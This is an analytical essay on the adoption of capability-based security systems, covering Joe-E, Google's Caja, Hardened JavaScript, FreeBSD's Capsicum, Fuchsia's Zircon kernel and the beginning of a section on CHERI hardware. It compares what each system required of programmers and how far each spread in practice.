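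The Joe-E checker is a plug-in for the Eclipse programming environment. It flags violations in packages that the programmer has marked as Joe-E, much as Eclipse flags compilation errors. It checks one file at a time and never rewrites the code. If a programmer declares that objects of a class can never change, the checker verifies this. It treats objects of undeclared classes as changeable. According to Miller, Chip Morningstar's first attempt at a checker worked on compiled code, but compiled Java can do things that the Java language forbids, so the designers moved to source code.

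In return, security reviewers have much less to read. Suppose a class keeps a log that other code may add to but not edit. In ordinary Java, a reviewer must read the whole application to be sure that nothing uses reflection to reach the log's private data. In a program written entirely in Joe-E, the reviewer needs to read only the log class.

### Making Java's libraries safe

Java's standard library was a bigger obstacle than the language, because its designers had not written it for capabilities. Mettler and colleagues went through the library and allowed only the classes, methods and fields that respected the capability rules, a process they call "taming".

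Java's `File` class shows the subtlety of making a library capability-safe. Its ordinary constructor turns any name into a file, so Mettler and colleagues removed it from Joe-E. They also removed `getParentFile()`, because a program holding one file could use it to climb to the root of the disk. A third call, which finds a named file inside a given directory, appears to limit access to that directory, but if the program passes `null` instead, Java treats the name as a path from the root and the program can open any file. Programmers need to find files in a directory, so Mettler and colleagues wrote a wrapper that rejects `null` before making the original call.

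Missing one unsafe method can undo the protection. E's developers had also tamed Java libraries, and the DarpaBrowser reviewers found that the developers had let several unsafe methods through by mistake. Mettler and colleagues were more cautious, but admitted that they might have made similar mistakes and called the process "a substantial weakness in our approach". They describe the set of classes they tamed as small but sufficient for useful programs, and give no count. Application developers could tame more classes themselves, with the same risk of mistakes.

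The paper reports two substantial applications. In the first, the Berkeley researchers ported an open-source HTML parsing library, originally more than 10,000 lines of Java, to Joe-E. The second was Waterken, a server that hosts web applications whose authors need not trust each other. It has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java, so reviewers cannot rely on Joe-E's guarantees for almost a quarter of the code.

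Waterken borrows E's vats and saves a vat's objects to disk after each message. It can find every change because Joe-E applications have no global variables where a change could be missed. The developers reviewed Waterken's security by tracing which capabilities its infrastructure exposed to applications, and found that this let them concentrate on a small part of the code at a time. This is useful experience, but Tyler Close both worked on Waterken and co-wrote the paper, which does not compare the review with one of an equivalent Java server.

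### Caja in Google's products

Web pages gave capability languages a more pressing use, because sites often want to include content that someone else wrote. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) noted in *Caja* that web applications such as webmail usually stripped the scripts out of such content. Google's Caja was meant to let the scripts run safely. It compiled a third party's HTML, CSS and JavaScript into a form that a site could place directly in its page, and the site decided which objects the embedded code received.

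According to Mettler and colleagues, developers could either write new code in Cajita, a restricted subset of JavaScript, or have Caja translate existing JavaScript. Translation required much less of them than Joe-E did, since Joe-E's designers had explicitly not tried to make existing Java code easy to convert.

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Vulnerabilities in Caja Tool*, Google Apps Script, which lets people write scripts for Google Docs, used Caja to embed web content. The script writers were behind a capability boundary whether or not they had heard of capabilities. On the adoption scale, this use counts as "on by default in a platform".

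According to the same SecurityWeek report, the researcher Michał Bentkowski found flaws in Caja that could have let attackers run scripts on Google's own domains. Google patched them, but more flaws followed. In April 2018 Kevin Reid posted a security advisory to the project's mailing list about an optional feature in a mode that the developers had already deprecated.

Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021. It said that nobody had actively maintained the project to keep up with research on web security, and that Google's own engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities. It did not cite any difficulty that developers had with capabilities. Caja also took a lot of work because it imitated newer JavaScript features on older browsers and had to anticipate what every browser would do with HTML and CSS. Its developers were in effect taming a library that other companies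 kept changing.

Google told people who used Caja to filter HTML and CSS to switch to its Closure toolkit, which Search, Gmail, Docs and Maps use. Closure's filters replace only part of Caja, because they do not let third-party code run with limited authority. Some of Caja's outside users apparently needed only the filter. For example, the popular interactive programming tool Jupyter Notebook used an outdated version of Caja to clean its input, according to releasealert.dev's *CVE-2021-32798*. A known bypass for that version let a malicious notebook run code on the victim's computer.

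### Hardened JavaScript and Endo

Miller's slides *From E to EcmaScript and back again* trace a line from E through Caja to Secure ECMAScript (SES). ECMAScript is the formal name of JavaScript, and the newer name for SES is Hardened JavaScript. SES is also the name of the software library that provides it. The Endo project develops that library and tools for passing messages between programs.

SES changes the environment in which code runs, whereas Caja translated the code itself. The host program first calls `lockdown()`, which protects the built-in objects that all JavaScript code shares, so that one component cannot alter them to attack another. It then runs untrusted code in a compartment. According to the SES documentation, a compartment starts with no ambient authority, not even `fetch`, the standard function for network requests. The host can add specific functions or objects. Before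 sharing an object, a programmer calls `harden()` on it to prevent recipients from modifying it.

Programmers can mistake a hardened object for one that cannot change. In an example on the Hardened JavaScript site, a developer hardens an object with a method that increases a counter. Nobody can replace the method, but calling it still increases the counter. Developers must therefore work out what a recipient can still do with a hardened object.

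Existing libraries are much less of a problem for Endo than they were for Joe-E. Endo's developers claim, without giving a count, that most libraries for Node.js, the usual way to run JavaScript outside a browser, work in Endo unchanged because they rarely modify global objects. The main exceptions are shims, which add missing features by altering the shared environment. A library that runs unchanged may still need its host to grant it access, such as network access to download data. A host that grants every library all the access it requests will have few compatibility problems but will get little protection.

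The best-documented user is MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet whose Snaps feature lets outsiders write plug-ins. According to MetaMask's *Snaps execution environment*, these plug-ins cannot access the web page's structure or Node.js's built-in functions, and need permission to use `fetch`. MetaMask also uses a tool called LavaMoat to confine the libraries inside its own software. Because a malicious library could steal money from the wallet, MetaMask has an unusually direct reason to accept the extra work.

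Agoric's *SES* lists two more users: Moddable, which runs JavaScript on embedded devices, and Salesforce, which uses a version derived from code it developed with Agoric. Agoric says the Salesforce version has an ecosystem of five million developers. Agoric has an interest in promoting SES, which it uses for its own smart contracts. The five million are also developers on Salesforce's platform, and most of them probably never chose or studied a capability language.

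Still, Snaps alone puts Hardened JavaScript on the last step of the adoption scale, because outside programmers write code for an environment that depends on it. Endo is also still active. The open-source project index Ecosyste.ms recorded changes to Endo's code in April 2026. It also listed about 1,000 GitHub stars and 587 open issues for Endo, though neither number measures how many people use it.

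### Unfamiliar ideas or missing libraries?

There is plenty of testimony that capabilities are unfamiliar, but little measurement. Mettler and colleagues think that most programmers are unlikely to be familiar with capability design and that using Joe-E well would probably require training, but they tested this only on themselves. A Habitat Chronicles post about the lack of a basic introduction says that existing accounts tended to be very long, very old, or tied to a particular language or operating system. On the other hand, Miller reports that several people who had learned capability discipline kept using it when security didn't matter, because it made their programs more modular. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and it leaves out anyone who tried the discipline and gave up.

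The 2010 paper gives the size of the HTML parser before the port, but not how many lines changed or how long the work took. The evidence on programmers' effort therefore has to come from comparing the systems, which differ in several ways at once.

E had unfamiliar syntax and concurrency. Joe-E had neither in its basic form, but the reported applications still came from its own developers. This suggests that new syntax was not the main barrier. The underlying ideas may still have been one, because a Joe-E programmer had to decide which object should hold which authority.

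Hardened JavaScript rests on the same ideas as Joe-E and has attracted outside users. It differs from Joe-E in that its users could bring many of their libraries with them, and few of them need to understand the ideas in depth. The developers of MetaMask decide what a plug-in may reach, and the plug-in's author works within those limits. Mettler and colleagues had proposed this division of labour in 2010, with an expert designing the boundaries between modules and less specialised programmers writing modules that pass the checker. Missing libraries are harder to work around than a lack of expertise, since a programmer who needs a missing class is stuck however well they understand capabilities.

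Missing libraries therefore probably hurt adoption more than unfamiliar ideas did. The comparison is imperfect, because JavaScript platforms also urgently needed to run strangers' code and had owners who could impose the rules, while Joe-E was a university project that individual programmers used voluntarily.

The two obstacles also reinforced each other. Taming a library required understanding capabilities well enough to notice what `null` does in a file constructor, and few people understood them that well. Because there were too few experts, there were also too few safe libraries, which held back even programmers who were willing to learn.

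## How far did Capsicum spread, and what limited it?

*Capsicum: practical capabilities for UNIX* (Watson, Anderson, Laurie and colleagues, 2010) presented Capsicum as an extension to FreeBSD. Capsicum kept Unix and its libraries, and it did not affect programs that did not use the new features. By contrast, Joe-E programmers could use only the Java classes that someone had tamed, and KeyKOS customers had to rewrite their UNIX programs to benefit fully. If compatibility had been the main obstacle for Joe-E and KeyKOS, Capsicum should have done much better.

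### Capability mode and descriptor rights

Capsicum has two parts. The first, capability mode, cuts a process off from global names. A process enters the mode by calling `cap_enter()` and can never leave it, and any process it starts afterwards is also in the mode. A process in this mode cannot open a file by its path, connect to a network address or signal another process by its process ID. It can use only the descriptors it holds and any it derives from them. For example, a process with a descriptor for the directory `/lib` can open `libc.so.7` inside it, but the kernel refuses `../etc/passwd` and `/etc/passwd`.

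Capsicum's original design rejected every path containing "..", including harmless ones. Watson and colleagues worried that two cooperating sandboxes could escape their assigned directory by moving directories while the kernel was checking a path. They chose the simplest rule that prevented this.

The second part attaches a set of rights to a file descriptor, so that a process can hold one that allows only reading. The 2010 design had about 60 rights. A process can remove rights from a descriptor but cannot add them, so it can pass on a copy with fewer rights than its own. Nearly every operation on a descriptor calls the function that converts the descriptor number into the kernel's internal record of the open file, and the kernel checks the rights there.

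A program needs both capability mode and limits on its descriptors. Limiting a descriptor to reading achieves little if the process can open the same file again by name, and capability mode alone does not remove excess rights from descriptors the process already holds.

### Sandboxing tcpdump

The tool tcpdump captures network packets and prints a description of each. Its packet-parsing code has a history of security holes, and attackers can often choose what packets it receives. It is also a good candidate for a sandbox because it opens what it needs early:

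1. With the user's ordinary authority, tcpdump compiles the user's search pattern into a filter and opens the capture device.
2. It calls `cap_enter()`.
3. It reads packets in a loop and prints them, using only the descriptors that it already holds.

Watson and colleagues made this change in two lines. They then listed the process's descriptors and found that tcpdump could still read what the user typed at the terminal. A few more lines limited the terminal descriptors to output.

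The sandbox also broke name lookup. By default tcpdump prints host names instead of numeric addresses, and it uses the C library to look them up. The library does not read its configuration file, `/etc/resolv.conf`, until the first lookup. By then tcpdump is in capability mode, so the kernel blocks access to the file. Watson and colleagues switched to a different resolver, which passes each query to a separate program on the same machine.

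Unix libraries often postpone work in this way to keep start-up fast. Time zones cause a similar problem, because the C library reads the zone file when a program first converts a time to local time. Programmers usually fix this by triggering the work before the program enters capability mode, but they have to know that it is needed. FreeBSD supplies helper functions for converting programs, and its tracing tool can record every operation that capability mode would block. Freeland (2025), in *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum*, reports that running a program under the tracer takes only a few seconds and almost always gives a decent starting point. A trace covers only what the program did during that run, so a rarely used option may still fail later.

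Libraries can also interfere in less obvious ways. David Drysdale, a Google engineer, described on the Capsicum-Linux (2015) blog how he converted `strings`, a small tool that prints the readable text in a file. The first of his four patches changed its functions to take an open file instead of a file name, much like the `countWords` change in Java. But `strings` relied on a library to recognise program files, and that library closed the file even when it could not interpret it, so `strings` could not then read the contents byte by byte. Drysdale had to duplicate the file descriptor before passing it to the library.

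### Casper's helper services

Some programs cannot open everything they need in advance. A network client, for example, may not know which server it needs until a user names one. FreeBSD provides Casper for such programs, which runs helper services outside the program's sandbox.

Before entering capability mode, the program opens a channel to a service such as `system.net`. Once inside, it calls `cap_getaddrinfo()` instead of `getaddrinfo()`. This sends the request over the channel to the Casper process, which looks up the name and returns the result. Other services look up users and groups or read system settings. Casper can also open files that the user named on the command line, which helps tools that accept many files and should not open them all at once.

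Freeland compares Casper services to "privilege silos", because a program that opens a channel for one purpose gets everything the service offers. A compromised program with the full network service could connect anywhere. The programmer can narrow the channel first, for example to looking up `freebsd.org` on port 80, but has to remember to do so. If no existing service fits, the programmer has to write one, including the functions that send requests, the code that carries them out and the code that limits them.

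### The cost of each conversion

The 2010 paper gives unusually specific figures for retrofitting. Watson and colleagues converted four programs.

| Program | Structure before conversion | Lines added or changed | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | One process that opens its resources early | 2, or about 10 with limits on the terminal | None noticeable |
| dhclient, which obtains a network address | Already split into privileged and unprivileged processes | 2 | None noticeable |
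| gzip, which compresses files | One process, not split | 409, about 16% more code | 2.37 ms per run |
| Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome | Already split, with sandboxes on other systems | About 100 | Not reported |

Programs with a suitable structure needed few changes. In gzip, Watson and colleagues had to separate the code that opens files from the risky code that compresses them, and most of the new lines pass requests between the two processes. The sandboxed version unexpectedly ran faster than the original, because the new process never received the compression level that the user chose and so used the wrong algorithm. The compiler could not detect the error, since the variable for the compression level existed in both processes.

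The figure for Chromium is low partly because Google had already built the browser to run its page-rendering processes in sandboxes, and the Capsicum team could reuse that work, including the message-passing code. For comparison, Chromium's sandbox took 22,350 lines on Windows and 11,301 with an early version of seccomp, Linux's system-call filter. The SELinux version took only 200, but its rules were broad enough to let a sandbox read every file in `/etc`. Capsicum compares well, but its own designers made the comparison, and their Chromium port was a prototype.

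Speed was not much of an obstacle to Capsicum's adoption. On a 1.86 GHz Xeon, entering capability mode took 1.22 microseconds, almost the same as `chroot()`, an older way of restricting a process to one directory. Checking rights added about 0.06 microseconds to each operation on a limited descriptor. This made `fstat()`, the fastest operation tested, about 10% slower, but reading 10,000 bytes only 4.4% slower. Creating a separate sandboxed process, exchanging one message with it and shutting it down took about 1.5 milliseconds. That delay matters when gzip compresses thousands of tiny files one at a time, but once files reached about 512 kilobytes, the sandboxed and ordinary versions of gzip ran within 5% of each other's speed.

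### Which FreeBSD programs use Capsicum

After the release without applications that Edge described, FreeBSD 10.0 turned Capsicum on by default and included several converted programs. Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Capsicum for FreeBSD*, an undated page from around the time of that release, lists thirteen:

- **Network and storage services:** dhclient, hastd, hastctl, iscsid, ctld, rwhod and rwho.
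- **Tracing and auditing:** tcpdump, kdump and auditdistd.
- **Other tools:** uniq, uefisign and fstyp.

Some of these programs use the sandbox only part of the time. A two-line change to tcpdump had demonstrated the idea, but a general release also had to work for people who wanted host names. At first tcpdump entered the sandbox only if the user turned off name lookup with `-n` and avoided two other options. Casper's name service removed the need for `-n`. The storage programs iscsid and ctld use the sandbox only while setting up a connection, because the kernel handles the rest.

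At least two more programs use Capsicum. OpenSSH 6.5 and later use it on FreeBSD to restrict the process that checks a user's credentials. *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* (Anderson, 2017) shows a change of about ten lines that puts bhyve, FreeBSD's virtual machine program, into capability mode. Anderson is one of Capsicum's designers. Bhyve is easier to sandbox because it opens most of its resources at the start.

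That makes fifteen named programs in a base system with hundreds. The current number is probably higher, but FreeBSD does not appear to publish a count of converted and unconverted programs. Conversion was still unfinished in the 2020s. FreeBSD's wiki page *Capsicum technologies*, last edited in November 2022, had a section for candidate programs that "should be relatively easy to sandbox". FreeBSD's mailing-list archive (2024) includes a weekly report from Hans Lu on a Google Summer of Code project called "capsicumizing base system".

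Capsicum therefore reached the "on by default in a platform" step of the adoption scale, since anyone who installs FreeBSD gets the sandboxed tcpdump. The last step is outside developers relying on the capability interface, and Capsicum has reached it to a small extent through OpenSSH, which the OpenBSD project develops.

### Chromium on FreeBSD

Accounts contradict each other on whether Chromium uses Capsicum. In a 2012 article, Edge expected FreeBSD 9.1 to include applications that used Capsicum, "presumably starting with Chromium". *capsicum dans linux ca bouge* (2014), a post on the French site LinuxFr, described the BSD version of Chrome as already using it.

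The project's own pages, however, suggest that the Capsicum version of Chromium was not part of the FreeBSD ports tree, the collection of build instructions through which users install outside software. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory lists *chromium-capsicum* as a separate version of the browser that people must download from its own GitHub repository. That repository lists unfinished work, such as finding out whether sandboxed processes need access to certain Chromium data files. Neither page describes the work as part of the ports tree.

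The Capsicum version of Chromium was probably only a research prototype, and FreeBSD users who install Chromium probably do not get it. The port's build files and patches would show whether a given release includes it. There is no good evidence that any other browser on FreeBSD ships with Capsicum.

### The attempt to bring Capsicum to Linux

Linux would have given Capsicum far more users and software than FreeBSD could. Meredydd Luff made a first port in 2012, and Drysdale based his own on it. In June 2014, Drysdale sent the Linux kernel developers eleven patches for comment (*Adding FreeBSD's Capsicum security framework*, Drysdale 2014). The patches covered descriptor rights and a way to keep file lookups beneath a given directory, but left capability mode for later.

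The patches touched 118 files, adding 2,840 lines and removing 535. Drysdale had to change about 100 places where the kernel converted a descriptor into an open file so that each specified which rights the operation needed. Corbet (2014), in *Capsicum for Linux*, expected this to provoke resistance. He also predicted that someone would ask why Linux needed Capsicum when it already had seccomp. But he saw an advantage in reusing the work developers had already done to convert applications for FreeBSD.

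Paolo Bonzini, replying for the virtual machine program QEMU, was sympathetic but brought up seccomp, which his team already used. Its filters "didn't help very much", because users can add virtual devices to a running machine. The filter therefore had to allow anything QEMU might need later. He liked the idea of attaching restrictions to descriptors, but suggested doing it with small filter programs and building the rest of Capsicum outside the kernel.

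Drysdale answered that filters could approximate Capsicum's rights but would miss some cases. For example, Linux programs can submit several reads and writes in one request, and a filter cannot distinguish them because the details are in memory it cannot inspect. A library that translated Capsicum's rights into filters would also need updating whenever Linux gained a new system call that other libraries used.

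Drysdale's second version, in July, built capability mode on seccomp, with some additions. Eric Biederman (2014), another kernel developer, called the changes to descriptor lookups "silly". He argued that Unix descriptors were already capabilities and that the kernel should store any restrictions in its record of the open file. He also suggested giving a sandboxed process a private view of the file system with only the files it needed. He complained that Capsicum had no way to revoke access.

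Biederman's design would have been simpler, but it conflicts with attenuation. When a program duplicates a descriptor, both copies refer to the same record. If the program then made that record read-only so that it could safely pass one copy to an untrusted process, it would lose its own ability to write. Capsicum avoids this by attaching rights to each descriptor.

Linux never adopted the port. According to Ecosyste.ms, Google's repository for it is archived and last changed in June 2020. On a FreeBSD mailing list (2026), Alan Somers called the project "dead", and Ed Maste agreed that FreeBSD was the only remaining user of its test suite.

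One idea from Capsicum survived in Linux. Aleksa Sarai later added an option that stops a file lookup from leaving a given directory, and in *namei*, Sarai traces the idea through Drysdale's patches to Capsicum. The option is useful to any program that unpacks archives, and it did not require changes throughout the kernel or a new way of structuring applications.

### What seccomp and pledge ask of a programmer

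Seccomp and OpenBSD's `pledge()` also let a program restrict itself, but they filter the operations it can request instead of limiting it to particular resources.

| Mechanism | What the author has to do | What the author still has to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp with filters | Write a small program that checks each system call, or use a library that generates one | Allowing one call while blocking an equivalent one, and calls that libraries start making after an update |
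| `pledge()` | List categories of operation in one call, such as `"stdio rpath"` | Categories that are too broad, such as permission to write any file the user can write |
| Capsicum | Open resources early, limit their rights and call `cap_enter()`, or split the program | Libraries that open files late, and descriptors left open by mistake |

Seccomp's first version, from 2005, allowed little more than reading and writing files that were already open. It was easy to enter but too restrictive for most programs. The later version lets programmers decide what to allow, but they then need to know a great deal about the kernel. Anderson gives the example of a filter that blocks `open()` but permits `openat()`, which can do the same job. A filter also cannot safely check file names, because another process may change what a name refers to after the filter checks it but before the kernel opens the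 file.

A call to OpenBSD's `pledge()` is much easier to write than Capsicum code. Anderson accepts that `pledge()`'s categories may describe simple tools adequately, but argues that they mean little for complex programs. In 2017 he also criticised `pledge()` for dropping its restrictions when a process started a different program. OpenBSD has since added ways to restrict the new program and to limit which paths a process can use, so his comparison is out of date on those points.

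Freeland imagines a background program that relays messages between users' programs and a hardware device. Under Capsicum, it can open the device and its main socket in advance, but it needs help from a Casper process to signal other programs or write to shared memory that they name. Under `pledge()`, the developer can allow the device, the socket and the signals by naming two categories, but no category covers the shared memory. Capsicum can handle the whole job with narrower authority, but the developer has to write and maintain a Casper service.

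### Why so few programs?

Capsicum is strong evidence that POSIX compatibility is not enough for wide adoption. FreeBSD kept running existing programs unchanged, and the first conversions, in 2010, took only two lines of code, yet developers were still converting the base system fourteen years later.

The effort of retrofitting programs explains part of this, but lines of code are a poor measure of that effort. Developers must find out what a program and its libraries will need, decide where to split it, and check that nothing has quietly stopped working. Watson and colleagues themselves called programmability "the single largest problem" with Capsicum and similar approaches. They noted that splitting a program turns ordinary development into something like writing a distributed system, which is harder to debug and maintain.

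It explains less about Chromium, where most of that work was already done. Someone still had to update and test the remaining 100 lines as a very large browser changed, for the benefit of FreeBSD's relatively few desktop users. Google had a much stronger reason to maintain sandboxes for Windows, macOS and Linux. This is an inference, since neither Google nor the FreeBSD port's maintainers appear to have explained the decision.

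The small tools were easy to convert, but sandboxing a program like `uniq` prevents few serious attacks, so volunteers had little reason to hurry. A Linux port could have given them more reason by letting them protect many more users with the same work. But the kernel developers would have had to accept changes in about 100 places before most Linux applications could benefit, and application developers had no reason to write for an interface that Linux did not have.

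## How far did Google get with a new capability kernel in Fuchsia?

Capsicum's developers had to persuade other people to change their programs and kernels. Google didn't have to do this for Fuchsia, an operating system it wrote from scratch around a new capability kernel called Zircon. It could pay engineers for years, choose the hardware, and send the result to devices it had already sold. The code became public in August 2016, and the first product to run Fuchsia was a smart display, in May 2021.

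### Objects, handles and rights

Zircon manages objects such as processes, blocks of memory, and channels, which are two-ended links that carry messages between programs. A program uses an object through a handle, which it sees as a 32-bit integer. According to Fuchsia's *Zircon Kernel Concepts*, the kernel checks that the integer refers to an entry in the calling process's handle table, that the object is of the right type, and that the handle carries the rights the operation needs. As with Unix file descriptors, a program gains no new authority by making up a number.

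Each handle carries its own rights to an object, including separate rights to read, to write, to duplicate the handle and to transfer it to another process. A program can therefore keep a handle that allows writing to a block of memory and give another program a duplicate that only allows reading, which is called attenuation. When a program sends a handle through a channel, the kernel removes it from the sender's table and adds it to the recipient's table when the recipient reads the message. A sender that wants to keep access must duplicate the handle first.

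A few operations, such as reading the clock, need no handle. Programs can create some objects without one, within limits set by the "job", or group of processes, that they belong to. Everything else depends on the handles a process has received. Fuchsia's *Software isolation model* describes a new process as having no capabilities until its creator passes it some.

### One component gets network access

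A system program called component manager usually hands out these first handles. Programmers package software as components, and each component has a manifest, a file that declares which capabilities it needs and which it provides. Components form a tree, and a parent controls which capabilities reach its children. A manifest can `use` a capability, `offer` one to a child, or `expose` one to the parent. Component manager reads the manifests and makes the connections.

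One component, http-client, makes web requests for other programs. It has the same parent as netstack, which implements the network protocols, and dns-resolver, which looks up host names. Fuchsia's network manifest and a later version of the same file contain offers like these, simplified and combined here:

```
offer: [
  { protocol: "fuchsia.posix.socket.Provider",
    from: "#netstack", to: "#http-client" },
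  { protocol: "fuchsia.net.name.Lookup",
    from: "#dns-resolver", to: "#http-client" },
  { directory: "root-ssl-certificates",
    from: "parent", to: "#http-client" },
]
```

Fuchsia's *Life of a protocol open* sets out how such declarations become a working connection. For http-client, the steps would be these.

1. Component manager reads the `use` lines in http-client's manifest and starts it with a namespace, a private set of directories. One of them, `/svc`, is a channel to component manager itself.
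2. The program calls `socket()`, the ordinary POSIX function. A library creates a new channel, keeps one end, and sends the other through `/svc` with a request for `fuchsia.posix.socket.Provider`.
3. Component manager looks in the parent's manifest for an offer of that protocol to http-client, and finds that it comes from netstack.
4. It checks that netstack's manifest exposes the protocol.
5. It starts netstack if necessary and gives it the other end of the channel. After that, http-client and netstack communicate directly.

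If someone deleted the first offer, component manager would log an error and close the channel, and http-client could not create a socket. The string `/svc/fuchsia.posix.socket.Provider` works only in a namespace where component manager has put it, although it looks like a Unix path.

The protection is coarse in that the offer lists no servers or ports. An attacker who took over http-client could probably contact any address, as with a Casper channel that nobody has narrowed. The parent can narrow access by putting a proxy in between, and a Fuchsia (2024) configuration file adds one between netstack and the programs that use sockets. The file also makes the device reboot if the proxy stops, because Fuchsia's POSIX library cannot yet reconnect to a service that has stopped.

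Every component on the route must declare the capability, much as every function between `main` and `countWords` needed an extra parameter. Fuchsia's engineers warn that nobody can be sure a route works until a program tries it, since an update to one package can break it. Although Fuchsia's *Secure* promises "no ambient authority", each component automatically receives access to its own package and a protocol for managing its children. These exceptions give a component much less authority than a Unix account has.

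### Keeping part of POSIX

Google's engineers wanted to reuse existing software, so they wrote a library called POSIX Lite, which translates many POSIX calls into messages to Fuchsia services. Developers have to recompile their programs to use it and sometimes edit them. For example, POSIX Lite leaves out `kill()` because that function identifies the process to stop by a global number, whereas Zircon's equivalent requires a handle to the process.

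The POSIX networking interface was easier to keep. *RFC-0184* (2022), a Fuchsia design proposal, committed the system to POSIX-style sockets so that developers could port code and write new programs with functions they already knew. It acknowledged that POSIX was not designed for capabilities, and that supporting it might hinder a better interface designed for Fuchsia. But much of Fuchsia's own code already used sockets, and the proposal called abandoning them "counterproductive and short-sighted".

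Linux lets two programs share a network port only if they run under the same user ID. Fuchsia has no user IDs, so it dropped that condition. Such incompatibilities are minor. In the http-client example, a program can call `socket()` as it would on Unix but has no network access unless its parent grants it. POSIX conflicts with capabilities only where it relies on global names.

### Running Linux programs with Starnix

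Many Android apps include modules that their developers compiled for Linux, and Google could not recompile other companies' modules without the source code. Fuchsia's *RFC-0082* proposed Starnix, a program that runs unmodified Linux software on Zircon.

Starnix resembles KeyNIX, which ran UNIX programs on KeyKOS. When a Linux program makes a system call, Zircon passes control to Starnix, which interprets the call and carries it out with Fuchsia's own services. For a `write()`, Starnix looks up the program's file descriptor in a table, finds the channel behind it, and sends the data through that channel. For a `kill()`, it looks up the process number in another table and uses the handle it finds there.

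The engineers considered running Linux itself in a virtual machine, which would have saved them from reimplementing hundreds of system calls. But Linux would then have scheduled its own programs and managed its own devices, separately from the rest of Fuchsia. Translating the calls inside Zircon would have been faster, but they wanted to keep the kernel small enough to reason about, so Starnix runs as an ordinary program. Its first version caught Linux system calls as errors, which the designers expected to be too slow for real use. Fuchsia's *RFC-0261* later proposed new kernel features, known as Restricted Mode, to speed it up.

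Fuchsia's protection still applies to a Linux program in Starnix, but at the boundary of its container. The container consists of a Starnix instance and all the Linux programs inside it. Fuchsia's file and network services treat Starnix like any other client, so the container can reach only what its parent has routed to it. Starnix uses its own namespace to assemble even the "global" file system that Linux programs see. Two programs that must not trust each other can run in separate Starnix instances, without the overhead of two virtual machines.

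Linux's rules still apply inside a container. Programs share file names and process numbers, and Starnix decides what each program may do from its user and group IDs. Starnix uses capabilities on the programs' behalf that they do not hold themselves, so it could become a confused deputy. A program that took control of Starnix would gain access to everything the container can reach. Key Logic had met the same limit with KeyNIX. Starnix's designers planned to write it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and asked for a detailed security review of its access checks.

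### Which devices received Fuchsia

In May 2021 Google told 9to5Google that it was starting to move the first Nest Hub, a smart display from 2018, from its Linux-based software to Fuchsia. Owners would notice almost no change, because Google had written the display's interface with Flutter, a toolkit for apps that run on several operating systems. By August Google was sending the update to every first-generation Nest Hub.

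In October 2021 Google was hiring people to take Fuchsia to "additional smart devices and other form factors", possibly including hardware from other makers, according to The Verge's *Google’s plans for Fuchsia OS teased in job listings* (2021). Company-wide layoffs announced in January 2023 affected 16% of Fuchsia's staff. The second-generation Nest Hub began receiving Fuchsia that May, but in July Bradshaw (2023) reported on 9to5Google that Google had dropped its plan to put Fuchsia on its smart speakers. By March 2024 all three Nest Hub models, including the larger Nest Hub Max, were running Fuchsia 16, according to 9to5Google (2024).

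Those three displays are the only consumer products known to run Fuchsia. Android Authority's *I’ve used Nest Hubs for years* (2026) noted in January that Google had not updated the Nest Hub's hardware since 2021 or the Max's since 2019. GoogleWatchBlog's *Fuchsia ist wieder da!* (2026), from March, described Fuchsia as a hidden layer under old smart displays that Google still maintains internally. For laptops, Google is preparing Aluminium OS, which unites ChromeOS and Android, both of which use the Linux kernel. Google's Android president, Sameer Samat, discussed the platform in Android Authority's *Google talks Aluminium OS* (2026).

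Google is still releasing new versions of Fuchsia. The Fuchsia (2026) release notes for version F29 are dated 7 January, and F31 followed in July. Google promises that the speakers and displays it supports today will keep working with its newer services, according to Fakti.bg's *Google to discontinue its apps for home devices*, but that does not commit it to keeping Fuchsia on them.

Fuchsia is "on by default in a platform" on the adoption scale, because every updated Nest Hub runs a capability kernel without its owner having to choose one. It has not reached the last step, because outside developers do not appear to write products that depend on Zircon's capabilities, and no shipped device is known to run Android apps through Starnix.

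### What money and control did not solve

The Nest Hub was about as easy a target as a new operating system could have. Google had to support only three models, while CapROS had to keep up with a changing PC market. Google owned the most important application, and Flutter made it portable. Buyers did not have to choose Fuchsia, and most probably never heard of it. Under these conditions, Fuchsia replaced a Linux-based system in people's homes, which is good evidence that a capability design works in an ordinary product.

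Phones and laptops need other companies' apps, which Google could not recompile itself. It could have paid developers to port them, but it already owned Android and ChromeOS, which had the apps. A Fuchsia laptop would have needed an advantage large enough to justify maintaining another platform. Better isolation between programs may not have been enough, particularly since Linux apps running through Starnix would have lost some of it. The more of a device's software ran that way, the closer its security would have been to that of the Linux devices Google already sold.

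Most of this would have happened to any new kernel. Microsoft also had trouble imitating Linux, even though Windows is not built around capabilities and already had a huge market. Its first Windows Subsystem for Linux translated Linux system calls in much the same way as Starnix. According to the Starnix proposal, it suffered because Linux programs relied on a file system that performed differently from Windows's own, and Microsoft replaced it with a second version that runs a real Linux kernel in a virtual machine.

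The capability design created some extra work for engineers, who had to find substitutes for process numbers, user IDs and the global file system, and give each component a manifest with a working route. Fuchsia's proposals describe these as engineering problems and mostly offer solutions. This work may still have lengthened the five years between the public code and the first product, but there is no comparable project without capabilities to measure against. Google does not appear to have explained publicly why Fuchsia did not expand beyond displays.

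Google's next smart display would be a better test than a laptop, because it would need few outside apps. GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home Display* (2026) reported in May that the name of such a device had appeared in Google's Home app, but did not report which operating system it would run. If Google chose Android for it, the likelier reason would be the expense of maintaining a separate system for a few products, rather than missing apps. Google would face that expense whether or not the separate system used capabilities.

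## Why is CHERI still mostly in prototypes and pilots?

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) changes the processor itself, whereas Fuchsia has a new kernel but runs on ordinary processors. The change allows every pointer in a program, meaning the value used to find something in memory, to be a capability. The University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, started the project in 2010 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Robert Watson and Ben Laurie, two of Capsicum's designers, worked on it.

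CHERI requires less work from programmers than most earlier capability systems did. They recompile their existing C and C++ code, usually with few changes, and the processor then stops many of the errors that attackers exploit. But CHERI needs new chips, and in early 2026 most organisations working with it still had only prototypes, development boards or processors simulated on reprogrammable hardware.

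### Bounds, permissions and a hidden tag

On a 64-bit computer, an ordinary pointer is a 64-bit address. A program can do arithmetic on it, and the processor will use whatever address results, even if it belongs to a different object. CHERI doubles the pointer to 128 bits. According to Watson, Chisnall and colleagues (2024), in *CHERI*, the extra space holds three things besides the address:

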